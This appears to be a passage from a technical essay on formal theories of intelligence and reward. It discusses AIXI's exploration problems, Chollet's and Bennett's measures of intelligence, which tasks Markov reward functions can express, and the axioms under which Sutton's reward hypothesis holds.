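Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and depends heavily on its prior. If it then stops exploring, it never corrects the prior's biases. One remedy is to make it explore even when this lowers its expected reward. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to an agent like AIXI. Its average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every environment in the class, whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior. This property, weak asymptotic optimality, still allows occasional periods of poor performance.

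Thompson sampling needs no separate exploration phase. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for about one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior, it would draw the punishing environment about 99 times in 100. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent eventually draws it too. If pressing red is best there, the agent presses red, and one nonzero reward rules out the punishing environment. Leike's 2016 thesis proved that the expected value of this method approaches the optimum in any environment in the class.

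Both remedies make the long-run guarantee independent of the machine, but both can be fatal to the agent. Leike and Hutter say that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. A Thompson sampler that draws an environment where the cupboard contains a reward will walk into the cupboard. As with AIQI, this isn't a failure under asymptotic optimality. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could even satisfy the criterion by seeking out a trap, because the best policy is easy to find there.

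Better exploration can't solve this problem. Imagine two flats that look identical. In one, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and the right door leads to a cupboard that locks forever. In the other, the doors are swapped. A robot that takes the left door with probability p has a value of at most p in the first flat and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them it gets no more than half the optimal value. No policy avoids this, because the robot can only learn which flat it is in by making an irreversible choice. A guarantee for every computable environment must therefore ignore permanent mistakes. A criterion that counts them needs a prior to assign a probability to each flat. But Leike's thesis shows that in environments where the agent can always recover, Thompson sampling's total loss grows more slowly than time, so the loss per step goes to zero.

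Legg and Hutter had already described a fatal choice of this kind to make a different point. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note each time he says yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says yes, and the questioner shoots him, while a dim player who says no survives. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence consists in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, and that actual success can be luck. This seems right, but which actions are "most likely" to succeed again depends on the prior, so the example doesn't help us choose one.

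### AIXI as an upper bound

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still use AIXI as an upper bound. They place human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores with AIXI at the upper end, although they say they don't use the score literally. They use "optimal" to mean only that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

The 2015 results don't contradict that statement, which is true by definition on every machine, including a dogmatic one where the highest-scoring agent presses grey for ever. The bound is informative about real systems only if the machine behind it gives reasonable weights to the environments we care about. The usual defence is that one machine can imitate another using a fixed number of extra bits. This works for prediction, but Leike and Hutter proved that it fails for action.

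The claim that AIXI learns as much as possible from a given amount of data is safer than claims that compare agents. It rests on Solomonoff's results about prediction, where changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on total error. Genewein and colleagues say that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, but that AIXI must eventually win as the set of tasks grows towards all computable tasks, if both have the same training data. This holds when AIXI's own machine sets the weights of the tasks, but AIXI may rank near the bottom when another machine sets them.

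As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal agent on it. Experience helps against a dogmatic prior if it includes the forbidden action. A single record of the red button giving any reward refutes ν. But one can build another dogmatic prior whose punishments start only after the record ends, and the record is no evidence against that one. The suggestion amounts to letting our own world determine the prior as far as it can. This may well be good engineering, but it makes the standard depend on the data somebody chose to collect.

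### Chollet's efficiency of learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can make a machine good at a task without making it intelligent. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a million, the first is more intelligent, provided it didn't start with more knowledge of chess.

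To calculate this, Chollet uses the lengths of shortest programs to measure how much of a solution a system already had and how much was new. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, therefore treats the definition as a descendant of the Legg-Hutter measure and calls both highly subjective. He is right that the result again depends on the choice of language. In a language with a built-in instruction for two-room flats, a robot that masters the flat counts as having learned almost nothing new.

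The choice matters less here, though, because Chollet's quantities are mostly ratios of program lengths. If the shortest solution takes 10,000 bits, a 100-bit interpreter hardly changes what share of it was new, whereas 100 bits can change an environment's weight in the Legg-Hutter sum by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The choice of which tasks to include and how to weight them matters more. Chollet makes this choice openly and favours tasks of the kind humans can do. He doesn't claim that his measure is free of human interests, so it doesn't compete with AIXI as an absolute standard.

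### Bennett's weakest rule

Bennett (2023) wants an objective standard of intelligence. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett traces AIXI's trouble to the idea that a mind is software. Descartes thought that mind and body interact through the pineal gland, and in Bennett's view AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. What software does depends on the machine that interprets it, so a claim about the software alone can't be objective. Bennett instead describes agent, body and environment together, as facts about a single set of states.

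The body supplies a vocabulary, a finite set of facts it can register or bring about. A statement is any set of these facts that can be true together, and a completion of a statement is any statement that contains it. A policy is itself a statement, and its weakness is the number of its completions. Solomonoff prefers the shortest program that fits the evidence. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) instead prefers the weakest policy that fits, meaning the least specific one. Bennett proves that if every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely, the weakest policy has the best chance of still being correct when the task is extended to new cases.

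Bennett also tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication, with sixteen possible cases of each. After 14 examples of addition, the weakest rule got all sixteen right in 68% of trials and the shortest rule in 24%. After 6 examples, the figures were 11% and 10%. For multiplication they were 46% and 21% after 14 examples, and 5% and 1% after 6. His later papers call this a 110–500% improvement, but the weakest rule's success rates were 1.1 to 5 times the shortest rule's, which is an improvement of 10–400%. The results are decent evidence that choosing the weakest rule can work better than choosing the shortest in small logical problems. The experiment doesn't test whether this holds when the vocabulary changes.

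A small example suggests that it needn't. Suppose the robot's vocabulary contains three facts: the walls are green, the door is open, and an alarm is ringing, which happens only when the walls are blue and the door is shut. The robot has succeeded with green walls and an open door, and failed while the alarm was ringing. Two of the policies that fit are "green" and "open". Each has two completions, itself and "green and open", so they are equally weak. If the vocabulary also includes a lamp that lights only when the walls are green and the door is shut, "green" gains a third completion, "green and lit", and becomes the weaker policy. If the lamp instead lights only when the walls are blue and the door is open, "open" becomes the weaker policy. The robot's evidence is the same in both cases, but its conclusion depends on which lamp its vocabulary includes.

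Bennett acknowledges part of this in the 2022 paper. He says that choosing the weakest policy is optimal for any vocabulary, but that the vocabulary restricts which tasks and policies exist, and that a poor one can make intelligence useless. He defends giving tasks equal probabilities by arguing that the environment has no preference among goals. But the vocabulary determines whether something counts as one task or two, so probabilities that are equal in one vocabulary are unequal in another.

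Avoiding this problem would require dropping the restricted vocabulary and admitting every possible fact. Bennett (2024) shows in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that any policy can then be stated as a single fact, so all policies are equally simple and simplicity is useless as a guide. Weakness has a different problem in that case, because the 2023 paper assumes infinitely many states and therefore infinitely many tasks, which can't all have the same positive probability. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence instead uses the vocabulary in which learning a given task efficiently is most useful. He notes that reaching the bound would require searching an infinite space of vocabularies.

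## Which tasks can a Markov reward function express?

AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure both take the agent's reward as given. A designer usually starts with a task and needs a reward that will make a reward-maximising agent do it. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that such a reward exists for every goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) began to test this claim systematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered only Markov rewards and found tasks that no such reward can express.

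The theorems involve a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first decides what the task is and then translates it into a reward for Bob. The theorems are about the translation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares the first step to the meaning of a sentence and the second to its form. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences among policies that it produces together with all the other rewards.

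Alice knows the environment, which has finitely many states and actions and includes the discount factor. She considers only deterministic policies that choose an action based on the current state. Abel and colleagues leave aside whether her reward also helps Bob learn quickly.

### What counts as a task

If a task is simply a policy that Bob should follow, Alice can express it by giving a reward of 1 whenever Bob does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that every such policy is optimal under some Markov reward, and call the problem in this form rather trivial.

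But a single policy doesn't determine how to rank the others. Suppose a robot on a grid should reach a goal square, and another square is on fire. Walking into the fire and standing still forever both fail, but Alice surely prefers the second. Skalse and Abate add that such rankings matter in practice because a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the policies the algorithm might find instead.

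Abel and colleagues therefore define three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | When a reward realises the task |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are acceptable | Every acceptable policy has a higher value than every other policy |
| Policy ordering | Which policies are better than, worse than or as good as which others | The values of the policies fall in that order |
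| Trajectory ordering | The same for sequences of N states and actions | The discounted sums of rewards fall in that order |

All values are measured from Bob's starting state. Both orderings may be partial, so Alice can leave some pairs unranked. A trajectory ordering can express conditions on how Bob reaches a goal, such as getting there safely within thirty steps or else reaching a halfway point within twenty.

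When a task is a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues normally require all of them to be optimal, and therefore equal in value. They also study a looser criterion, which lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each one has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose the robot's flat now has a moving floor that carries it into the other room at every step, whatever it does. Each room has a grey button and a red button, and the robot presses one of them before the floor moves. Alice wants it to always press one colour in the left room and the other colour in the right, but she doesn't mind which colour goes with which room. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or" (XOR).

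There are four policies. Let 1 stand for grey and 2 for red, and let V₁₂ be the value of pressing grey in the left room and red in the right. The robot starts on the left. With a discount factor of 0.9, its visits to the left room have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.26, and its visits to the right room have a total weight of about 4.74. The buttons don't affect where the robot goes, so these weights are the same for every policy. If L and R are the rewards for each button in the left and right rooms, then

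$$V_{12} = 5.26\,L_1 + 4.74\,R_2 \qquad V_{21} = 5.26\,L_2 + 4.74\,R_1$$

$$V_{11} = 5.26\,L_1 + 4.74\,R_1 \qquad V_{22} = 5.26\,L_2 + 4.74\,R_2$$

Adding the values in each row gives the same four terms, so whatever rewards Alice chooses,

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

Her two acceptable policies can't both beat the other two, because the left side would then be larger than the right. If she makes both optimal, all four policies are optimal. So no Markov reward function can express the task under either the stricter or the looser criterion. Such a function also can't express it as a policy ordering, or as an ordering of two-step trajectories, where the weights are 1 and 0.9 instead of 5.26 and 4.74.

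The equation depends on the moving floor, since in most environments the robot's actions affect which states it visits. But Abel and colleagues state that the XOR task remains inexpressible however the actions move the robot, and whatever the discount factor. A standard fact about MDPs explains why. If a policy is not optimal from every state, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state. Changing one button in either of Alice's acceptable policies gives an unacceptable one, so both acceptable policies would have to be optimal. Grey and red would then both be best in each room, so pressing grey everywhere would also be optimal, even though it is unacceptable.

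A less interesting failure occurs when two policies never lead to different behaviour. For example, if a wall separates the two rooms and the robot starts on the left, no reward can rank "grey here, red next door" above "grey here, grey next door". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) take cases like this as a sign that defining goals by behaviour can lead to unsatisfying conclusions. They also object that if a goal already consists of the policies that achieve it, the agent has little left to work out. They start instead from preferences over histories, and give axioms under which a Markov reward can express those preferences.

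The 2021 paper proves that, for each of the three kinds of task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward realises. Abel and Ho informally state a stronger version, that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. This fails in an environment with a single room, where a policy is just a choice of button and Alice can make any set of buttons optimal by giving them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The stronger version does hold in environments with at least two states and two actions. If Alice accepts only two policies, and they differ in exactly two states, that set is inexpressible by the argument about single changes.

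### Adding memory to the state

Abel and colleagues also give a more natural example. A robot on a grid observes only its coordinates, and Alice wants it to move always in the same direction, whether north, south, east or west. Suppose it may start on any square. As in the XOR task, all four policies would have to be optimal from every square. Every direction would then be best on every square, and a robot that zigzagged would do as well as one that went straight. (If the start is fixed, the task fails even more easily, because a robot that always goes north never visits most of the grid, and no reward can affect how its policy ranks according to what it would do there.)

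In a Google DeepMind blog post about the same work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that must walk all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward can't depend on that if the state contains only the robot's coordinates.

The difficulty disappears if the state also records the robot's last move. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for the first move and for any move that repeats the last one, and 0 for all others. Going straight in any of the four directions earns the maximum, and every change of direction reduces the total reward. In the flat with the moving floor, the state needs to record the last button pressed, and Alice rewards the robot for pressing the other one. Because the rooms alternate, the robot then presses one colour on the left and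 the other on the right, as she wanted.

This re-encoding is useful because the enlarged states still recur, and on the grid there are only about five times as many states as before. Longer memories require more states. Recording the last ten moves would multiply the number of states by about a million, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives a bound that grows exponentially with the length of the recorded history. A smaller memory is often enough if it keeps only what the reward depends on, as in *Reward Machines* (2020).

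Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that their results all come from the Markov restriction. They answer that allowing rewards to depend on history raises the question of whether the state must change too, and that it is natural to ask what Markov rewards can do when the environment's states are already fixed. The theorem shows that a Markov reward may be unable to express a task when the state omits something the task depends on, but it doesn't show that any of these tasks is impossible to express with every kind of reward.

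The restriction to Markov rewards matters in practice because someone has to notice when the state omits information the reward depends on. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet been served. If the state records only current requests, an agent that treats the reward as Markov will behave suboptimally.

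### A procedure for finding the reward

Alice doesn't have to guess whether her task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give a procedure that either finds a suitable reward or proves that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, as in the four equations above. In general,

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where ρ(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy π is expected to take action a in state s. Alice can calculate these numbers before choosing any reward, because they depend only on the policy and the environment. The requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve large systems of such inequalities efficiently.

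Given a set of acceptable policies, the program finds rewards that give them all equal value and maximize the margin ε by which they beat their unacceptable neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. If the largest possible ε is positive, the solution is Alice's reward. In the XOR task both unacceptable policies are neighbours, so the constraints are V₁₂ = V₂₁, V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂. Adding the two inequalities and using V₁₂ = V₂₁ gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁. Since V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁, ε can't be positive, and no reward expresses the task.

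Comparing acceptable policies only with their neighbours saves a lot of work. With 20 states and 3 actions there are about 3.5 billion policies, but each acceptable one has only 40 neighbours. These comparisons are enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. Suppose every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable neighbour of any acceptable policy. Then no such sequence of changes can leave the acceptable set, since the first step outside would lower the value, so the optimal policies are all acceptable. A sequence that starts from an unacceptable policy must therefore enter the set, and the last policy before it enters is one of these neighbours. The starting policy is no better than that neighbour, so it is worse than every acceptable policy.

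The procedures for all three kinds of task take polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. That size includes Alice's description of the task, which would be very long if she had to order all 3.5 billion policies. The result also requires rewards that can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy ordering is expressible is NP-hard if Alice must choose every reward from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1. Their proof uses rewards of 0 and 1 to represent false and true statements in a class of logic puzzles, and shows that a fast method for deciding expressibility would also solve those puzzles, for which nobody knows a fast method.

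### The same task in several environments

So far Alice has known which environment Bob will work in. If he might work in any of several environments with the same states and actions, she can look for one reward function that satisfies the inequalities for all of them. Abel and colleagues prove that such a function may not exist, even when each environment has a suitable one.

In one example with two states, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 moves it to the other. A second environment reverses these effects. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In the first environment, this policy leads the agent to the first state and keeps it there, so she should reward being in that state. In the second environment, the same policy leads the agent to the second state and keeps it there, so she should reward being in that one instead.

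The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If they may also depend on the action, the conflict in this example disappears, since Alice can reward the two state-action pairs she wants. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards, and the flat can be used to construct one for policy orderings. Suppose Alice ranks "always grey" first, the two mixed policies equal second, and "always red" last. On the floor that swaps rooms at every step, the mixed policies have equal values only if the penalty for pressing red is 0.9 times as large on the left as on the right. On a floor that carries the robot to the right room and leaves it there, the left room has weight 1 and the right room has weight 9, so the penalty must be 9 times as large on the left. No reward that depends only on room and button satisfies both conditions.

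Skalse and Abate find the same limitation in instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In any particular environment, Alice could list the states from which there is no way back and penalise entering them. But the list differs between environments, so no single reward works in all of them. Skalse and Abate consider such a list contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies a task for an agent that has yet to explore its environment. This seems a more serious problem for designers than the XOR task, because recording a few past moves in the state doesn't tell Alice which states are traps.

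### How common are inexpressible tasks?

An existence theorem doesn't establish whether the inexpressible tasks are rare. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran their procedure on each set. By default, the environments had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of policies in each set, and how much those policies differed.

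In nearly every setting, some sets of acceptable policies were inexpressible. The looser criterion, under which acceptable policies may differ in value, made clearly more sets expressible than the stricter one did. Sets were less often expressible when they were larger or their policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose, but conclude that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived cases.

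This is unsurprising, because four states and three actions allow 81 policies, which form 3,240 pairs, and few of those pairs can be the only optimal policies. The two policies in a pair must differ in only one state, because otherwise policies that mix their actions would also be optimal. Only 324 pairs meet this condition. But a designer would never ask for most random pairs. The experiment shows that inexpressible sets are common among all possible sets, but it doesn't measure how often a designer with a sensible task will encounter one.

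Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that their procedure had designed. They used a small grid with a goal, a fire and a slippery floor, where the agent moves at right angles to its intended direction 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were so cautious that, next to the fire, the agent aimed in a safe direction and relied on a slip to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly further from them, because that reward makes different policies optimal. The designed reward had an obvious advantage, since computing it requires knowing the acceptable policies in advance.

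### Rewards with several dimensions

Alice could use more than one reward instead of adding memory. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) rewards each action with a list of numbers and counts a policy as acceptable if its value in every dimension reaches a lower bound, without requiring it to maximise anything.

A two-dimensional reward is enough for the XOR task. Pressing grey earns (0, 0), pressing red earns (1, −1), and the discounted totals must be at least 2 in the first dimension and −8 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, this means the discounted number of red presses must lie between 2 and 8. A robot that always presses grey has a total of 0 and one that always presses red has a total of 10, so both fail. The mixed policies have totals of 5.26 and 4.74, so both pass.

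Miura explains this geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the numbers ρ(s, a), and each bound is a flat boundary with acceptable policies on one side. In the XOR task, the four policies are the corners of a parallelogram, with the two acceptable ones at opposite corners. No single straight line separates the acceptable pair from the other two, but a strip between two parallel lines can contain just the acceptable pair.

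Every deterministic policy is a corner of the region that all policies occupy, so a flat boundary can separate it from the others. Suitable rewards and bounds therefore exist for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that Alice doesn't try to separate policies that behave identically. The reward needs at most one dimension for each unacceptable policy, but there can be many such policies, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding the rewards.

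The result also covers only the policies that Alice has classified. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at every step to decide which button to press. This policy's discounted number of red presses is 5, so it satisfies both bounds, although it often presses the same colour in both rooms. Adding more bounds can't exclude it, because its point lies halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, and any bounds that admit both points admit every point between them. But the reward with one bit of memory ranks it below them, because it changes buttons only half the time.

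## When is the reward hypothesis true?

The theorems about Alice and Bob concern tasks in an environment that Alice already knows. Sutton's reward hypothesis is broader. It holds that having any goal amounts to seeking the highest expected total of a scalar reward, a single number that the agent receives at each step. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, if the hypothesis were true, an agent that was good enough at maximising reward would be all that AI needs. Bowling and colleagues point out this consequence and try to settle the hypothesis by stating exactly the conditions goals must meet for it to hold.

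### Goals as preferences

In their version, a goal is a preference between finite histories, and also between lotteries over histories, since Alice can rarely be sure what will happen. For example, a lottery might lead to the right room with probability 0.9 and the left room otherwise. These histories contain only observations and actions, because the theorem has to supply the reward. The definition doesn't depend on the environment, so Alice can prefer some histories to others before she knows which of them are possible in the flat. The robot has to work out how to bring about the better ones.

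She prefers one policy to another if, from some step on, she prefers the lottery it produces. If her ranking of the two lotteries keeps switching forever, she prefers neither policy.

Each step has a reward r and a discount γ between 0 and 1, and both may depend on that step's observation and action. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounting. If γ is always 1, rewards add up, and a policy with a higher average reward eventually accumulates more than one with a lower average. A step with γ = 0 ends an episode, because later rewards don't count. The hypothesis is then the mathematical claim that, for any preference Alice might have, some r and γ rank policies exactly as she does.

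### Four axioms about lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when a preference between lotteries amounts to maximising the expected value of some number. Write A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B", A ∼ B for "equally good", and pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Their four axioms are:

| Axiom | Requirement for all lotteries A, B and C |
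|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B, or B ≿ A, or both |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

Suppose you are choosing between a weekend by the sea, one in the city and one at home. Completeness requires that, for any two of them, you either prefer one or find them equally good. Transitivity requires that if you like the sea at least as much as the city, and the city at least as much as home, you also like the sea at least as much as home. Now suppose two coins have the same nonzero chance of landing heads. Heads gives you the sea on the first coin and the city on the second, while tails gives you home on both. Independence requires that if you prefer the sea to the city, you prefer to toss the first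 coin, whatever the chance of heads. Continuity requires that if you rank the city between the sea and home, there is some chance of the sea, with home otherwise, that you find exactly as good as the city for certain.

If a preference satisfies all four axioms, some utility function u assigns each history a number so that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility. Conversely, any preference that can be represented this way satisfies the axioms. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. If home has utility 2 and the sea has utility 8, and you find the city exactly as good as an even chance of either, the city must have utility 5.

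### A reward for any utility

These four axioms are already enough for a reward of a kind. When a step t extends the history h to h·t, let the reward be the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

Suppose Alice marks the log of the robot's shift after each step, and the robot's reward is the change in the mark. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final mark minus the mark for an empty log, so a robot that maximises expected reward also maximises the expected final mark. Alice's mark can depend on anything in the log, including whether the robot pressed different colours in the two rooms, as in the XOR task.

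This rescue has almost no content because the reward may depend on the entire history. At each step in the two-room flat, the robot stays, crosses or fails to cross, so there are about 3.5 billion possible histories after 20 steps. Alice's marking scheme must cover them all, and the reward adds no information to it. Bowling and colleagues note that the robot can't generally compute such a reward from its latest percept, and that even an outside observer with limited memory might be unable to compute it. The formula is useful when the mark depends on only a few features of the log, but the four axioms don't guarantee this. For example, if Alice rewards a first visit to the right room, one extra bit of memory is enough to compute the reward.

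The four axioms are still needed. If Alice's preference violates independence, it has no utility function of this kind, so letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help.

### The axiom that makes rewards Markov

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which limits how a first step can affect preferences about what follows. Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t placed in front of every history. For every step t and all lotteries A and B, the axiom requires

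$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

Suppose a coin flip decides whether you spend the weekend at the sea or at home, and one of the two weekends must begin with a dull train journey. (The journey before a weekend at home could be a round trip.) If γ is 1 for the journey, you don't mind which weekend it precedes, because the journey is equally dull either way and doesn't reduce the value of the weekend that follows.

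Suppose γ is ½, the sea is worth 8, home 2, an empty history 0 and the journey itself −1. The journey followed by the sea is then worth −1 + ½ × 8 = 3, and the journey followed by home is worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0, so the journey halves the difference between the weekends from 6 to 3. The weights in the axiom are now ⅔ and ⅓. The left side is worth ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 2 = 8/3, and the right side is worth ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 8 = 8/3.

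The theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when it has a utility function for which

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

with a reward and a discount that depend only on the step t. The proof in one direction is short. Set the utility of the empty history to zero, let r(t) be the utility of the history that contains only t, and put h for A and the empty history for B in the axiom. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the equation. Applied repeatedly, it turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of Markov rewards.

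Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for recovering the reward and discount from Alice's choices. Her break-even points between lotteries fix the reward for each step, and comparing a step with the same step taken twice reveals its discount. (If the step is worth exactly zero, twice is also worth zero, so she would have to compare it with a different pair of steps.)

The theorem covers preferences between all lotteries over histories, including lotteries that a particular environment never produces. If Alice's preference breaks an axiom only for histories in which the robot flies, a Markov reward may still rank every policy correctly in her flat, where the robot can't fly.

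A simple preference can violate temporal γ-indifference. Suppose you prefer curry to pasta, except on the day after a curry. Adding a curry the day before both dinners reverses your preference, and no discount between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal. If γ could be any positive number, the axiom would amount to a condition Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed in 2022, that adding the same first step to two lotteries never changes which is better. Capping γ at 1 also excludes goals for which a first step makes everything after it matter more.

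Wanting variety is not irrational, and the remedy that worked for the XOR task works here too. If the state records yesterday's dinner, a curry after a curry is a different step from a curry after pasta, so the two can have different rewards. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer observe more than the agent does, and they expect a version of the axiom restricted to consistent histories to cover such cases. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes a related approach, allowing preferences to depend on the full history but requiring a person always to agree with their future self once the next state is known. This requirement yields a step-by-step calculation of utility, which the paper uses to compress the history into a smaller state.

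### Incomparable and cyclical goals

Extra memory cannot fix violations of the other four axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang to challenge completeness. Chang argues that one thing can be greater than another only in some respect, such as mass or length. It's unclear in what respect we could compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast.

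Incomparability differs from indifference. If Alice were indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, she would prefer a slightly better walk to the breakfast. If she still has no preference after the improvement, the two are incomparable. Numbers can't represent that, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A reward can respect every comparison Alice does make, but it also has to rank the options she can't compare. A robot that maximises it will then trade happiness for justice at a rate she never chose. Since Alice hasn't contradicted herself, this looks like a real limit on what the framework can express.

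A group's preferences can be cyclical even when each member's are coherent. Suppose three flatmates vote on what the robot should do first. One ranks the chores floors, dishes, laundry; another ranks them dishes, laundry, floors; and the third ranks them laundry, floors, dishes. Majorities prefer the floors to the dishes, the dishes to the laundry, and the laundry to the floors. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can be cyclical, and that seems right here. Until the flatmates agree on how to break the cycle, the robot can't do what the group wants, whatever language they use to instruct it.

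### Attitudes to risk

The best-known challenge to independence is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one simplified version, many people prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option, so independence requires the same choice in both. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first choice implies u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Dividing by four gives 0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000), which contradicts the second choice.

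Ordinary risk aversion doesn't violate the axiom. Someone who values a second thousand pounds less than the first can have a utility function that rises ever more slowly, and will turn down many fair bets. The Allais pattern requires something more, such as valuing certainty for its own sake.

Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. On this view, someone who makes both choices may have misjudged one of them. This protects the theorem, but it also means that hardly anything people choose could count as evidence against the hypothesis.

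Some risk-sensitive goals look worse on inspection. Suppose Alice scores a lottery by its average return minus four times its variance, a measure of how widely the returns spread. A certain return of 0 scores 0. A fair coin toss between returns of 0 and 1 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5. Alice would therefore choose a certain 0 over a toss that could give her 1 and could not give her less than 0. On reflection, she would probably drop the formula.

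Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar penalty for an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should always choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is 1. They treat this as a failure of temporal γ-indifference that a richer state can fix. Remembering the first reward makes the best policy expressible. But the coin toss above shows that a variance penalty also breaks independence, so no reward can reproduce all of Alice's preferences between lotteries.

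### Limits on expected cost

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, raises a more practical challenge. A constrained MDP has several reward functions. The agent maximises one, while the others restrict which policies it may use. Szepesvári observes that real problems are often easiest to specify this way.

Suppose the robot delivers parcels and can spend a shift in one of three ways:

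| | Parcels delivered | Scratches to the walls |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 4 | 0 |
| Drive fast | 10 | 2 |

Alice wants as many parcels as possible, provided that the expected number of scratches is at most 1. She prefers any policy within the limit to any policy that exceeds it, so she prefers driving slowly to driving fast, which exceeds it. Her preference reverses when each policy is mixed equally with staying in. On average, the mixture with slow driving gives 2 parcels and no scratches, while the mixture with fast driving gives 5 parcels and 1 scratch. Both are within the limit, so she prefers the mixture with fast driving. This reversal violates independence.

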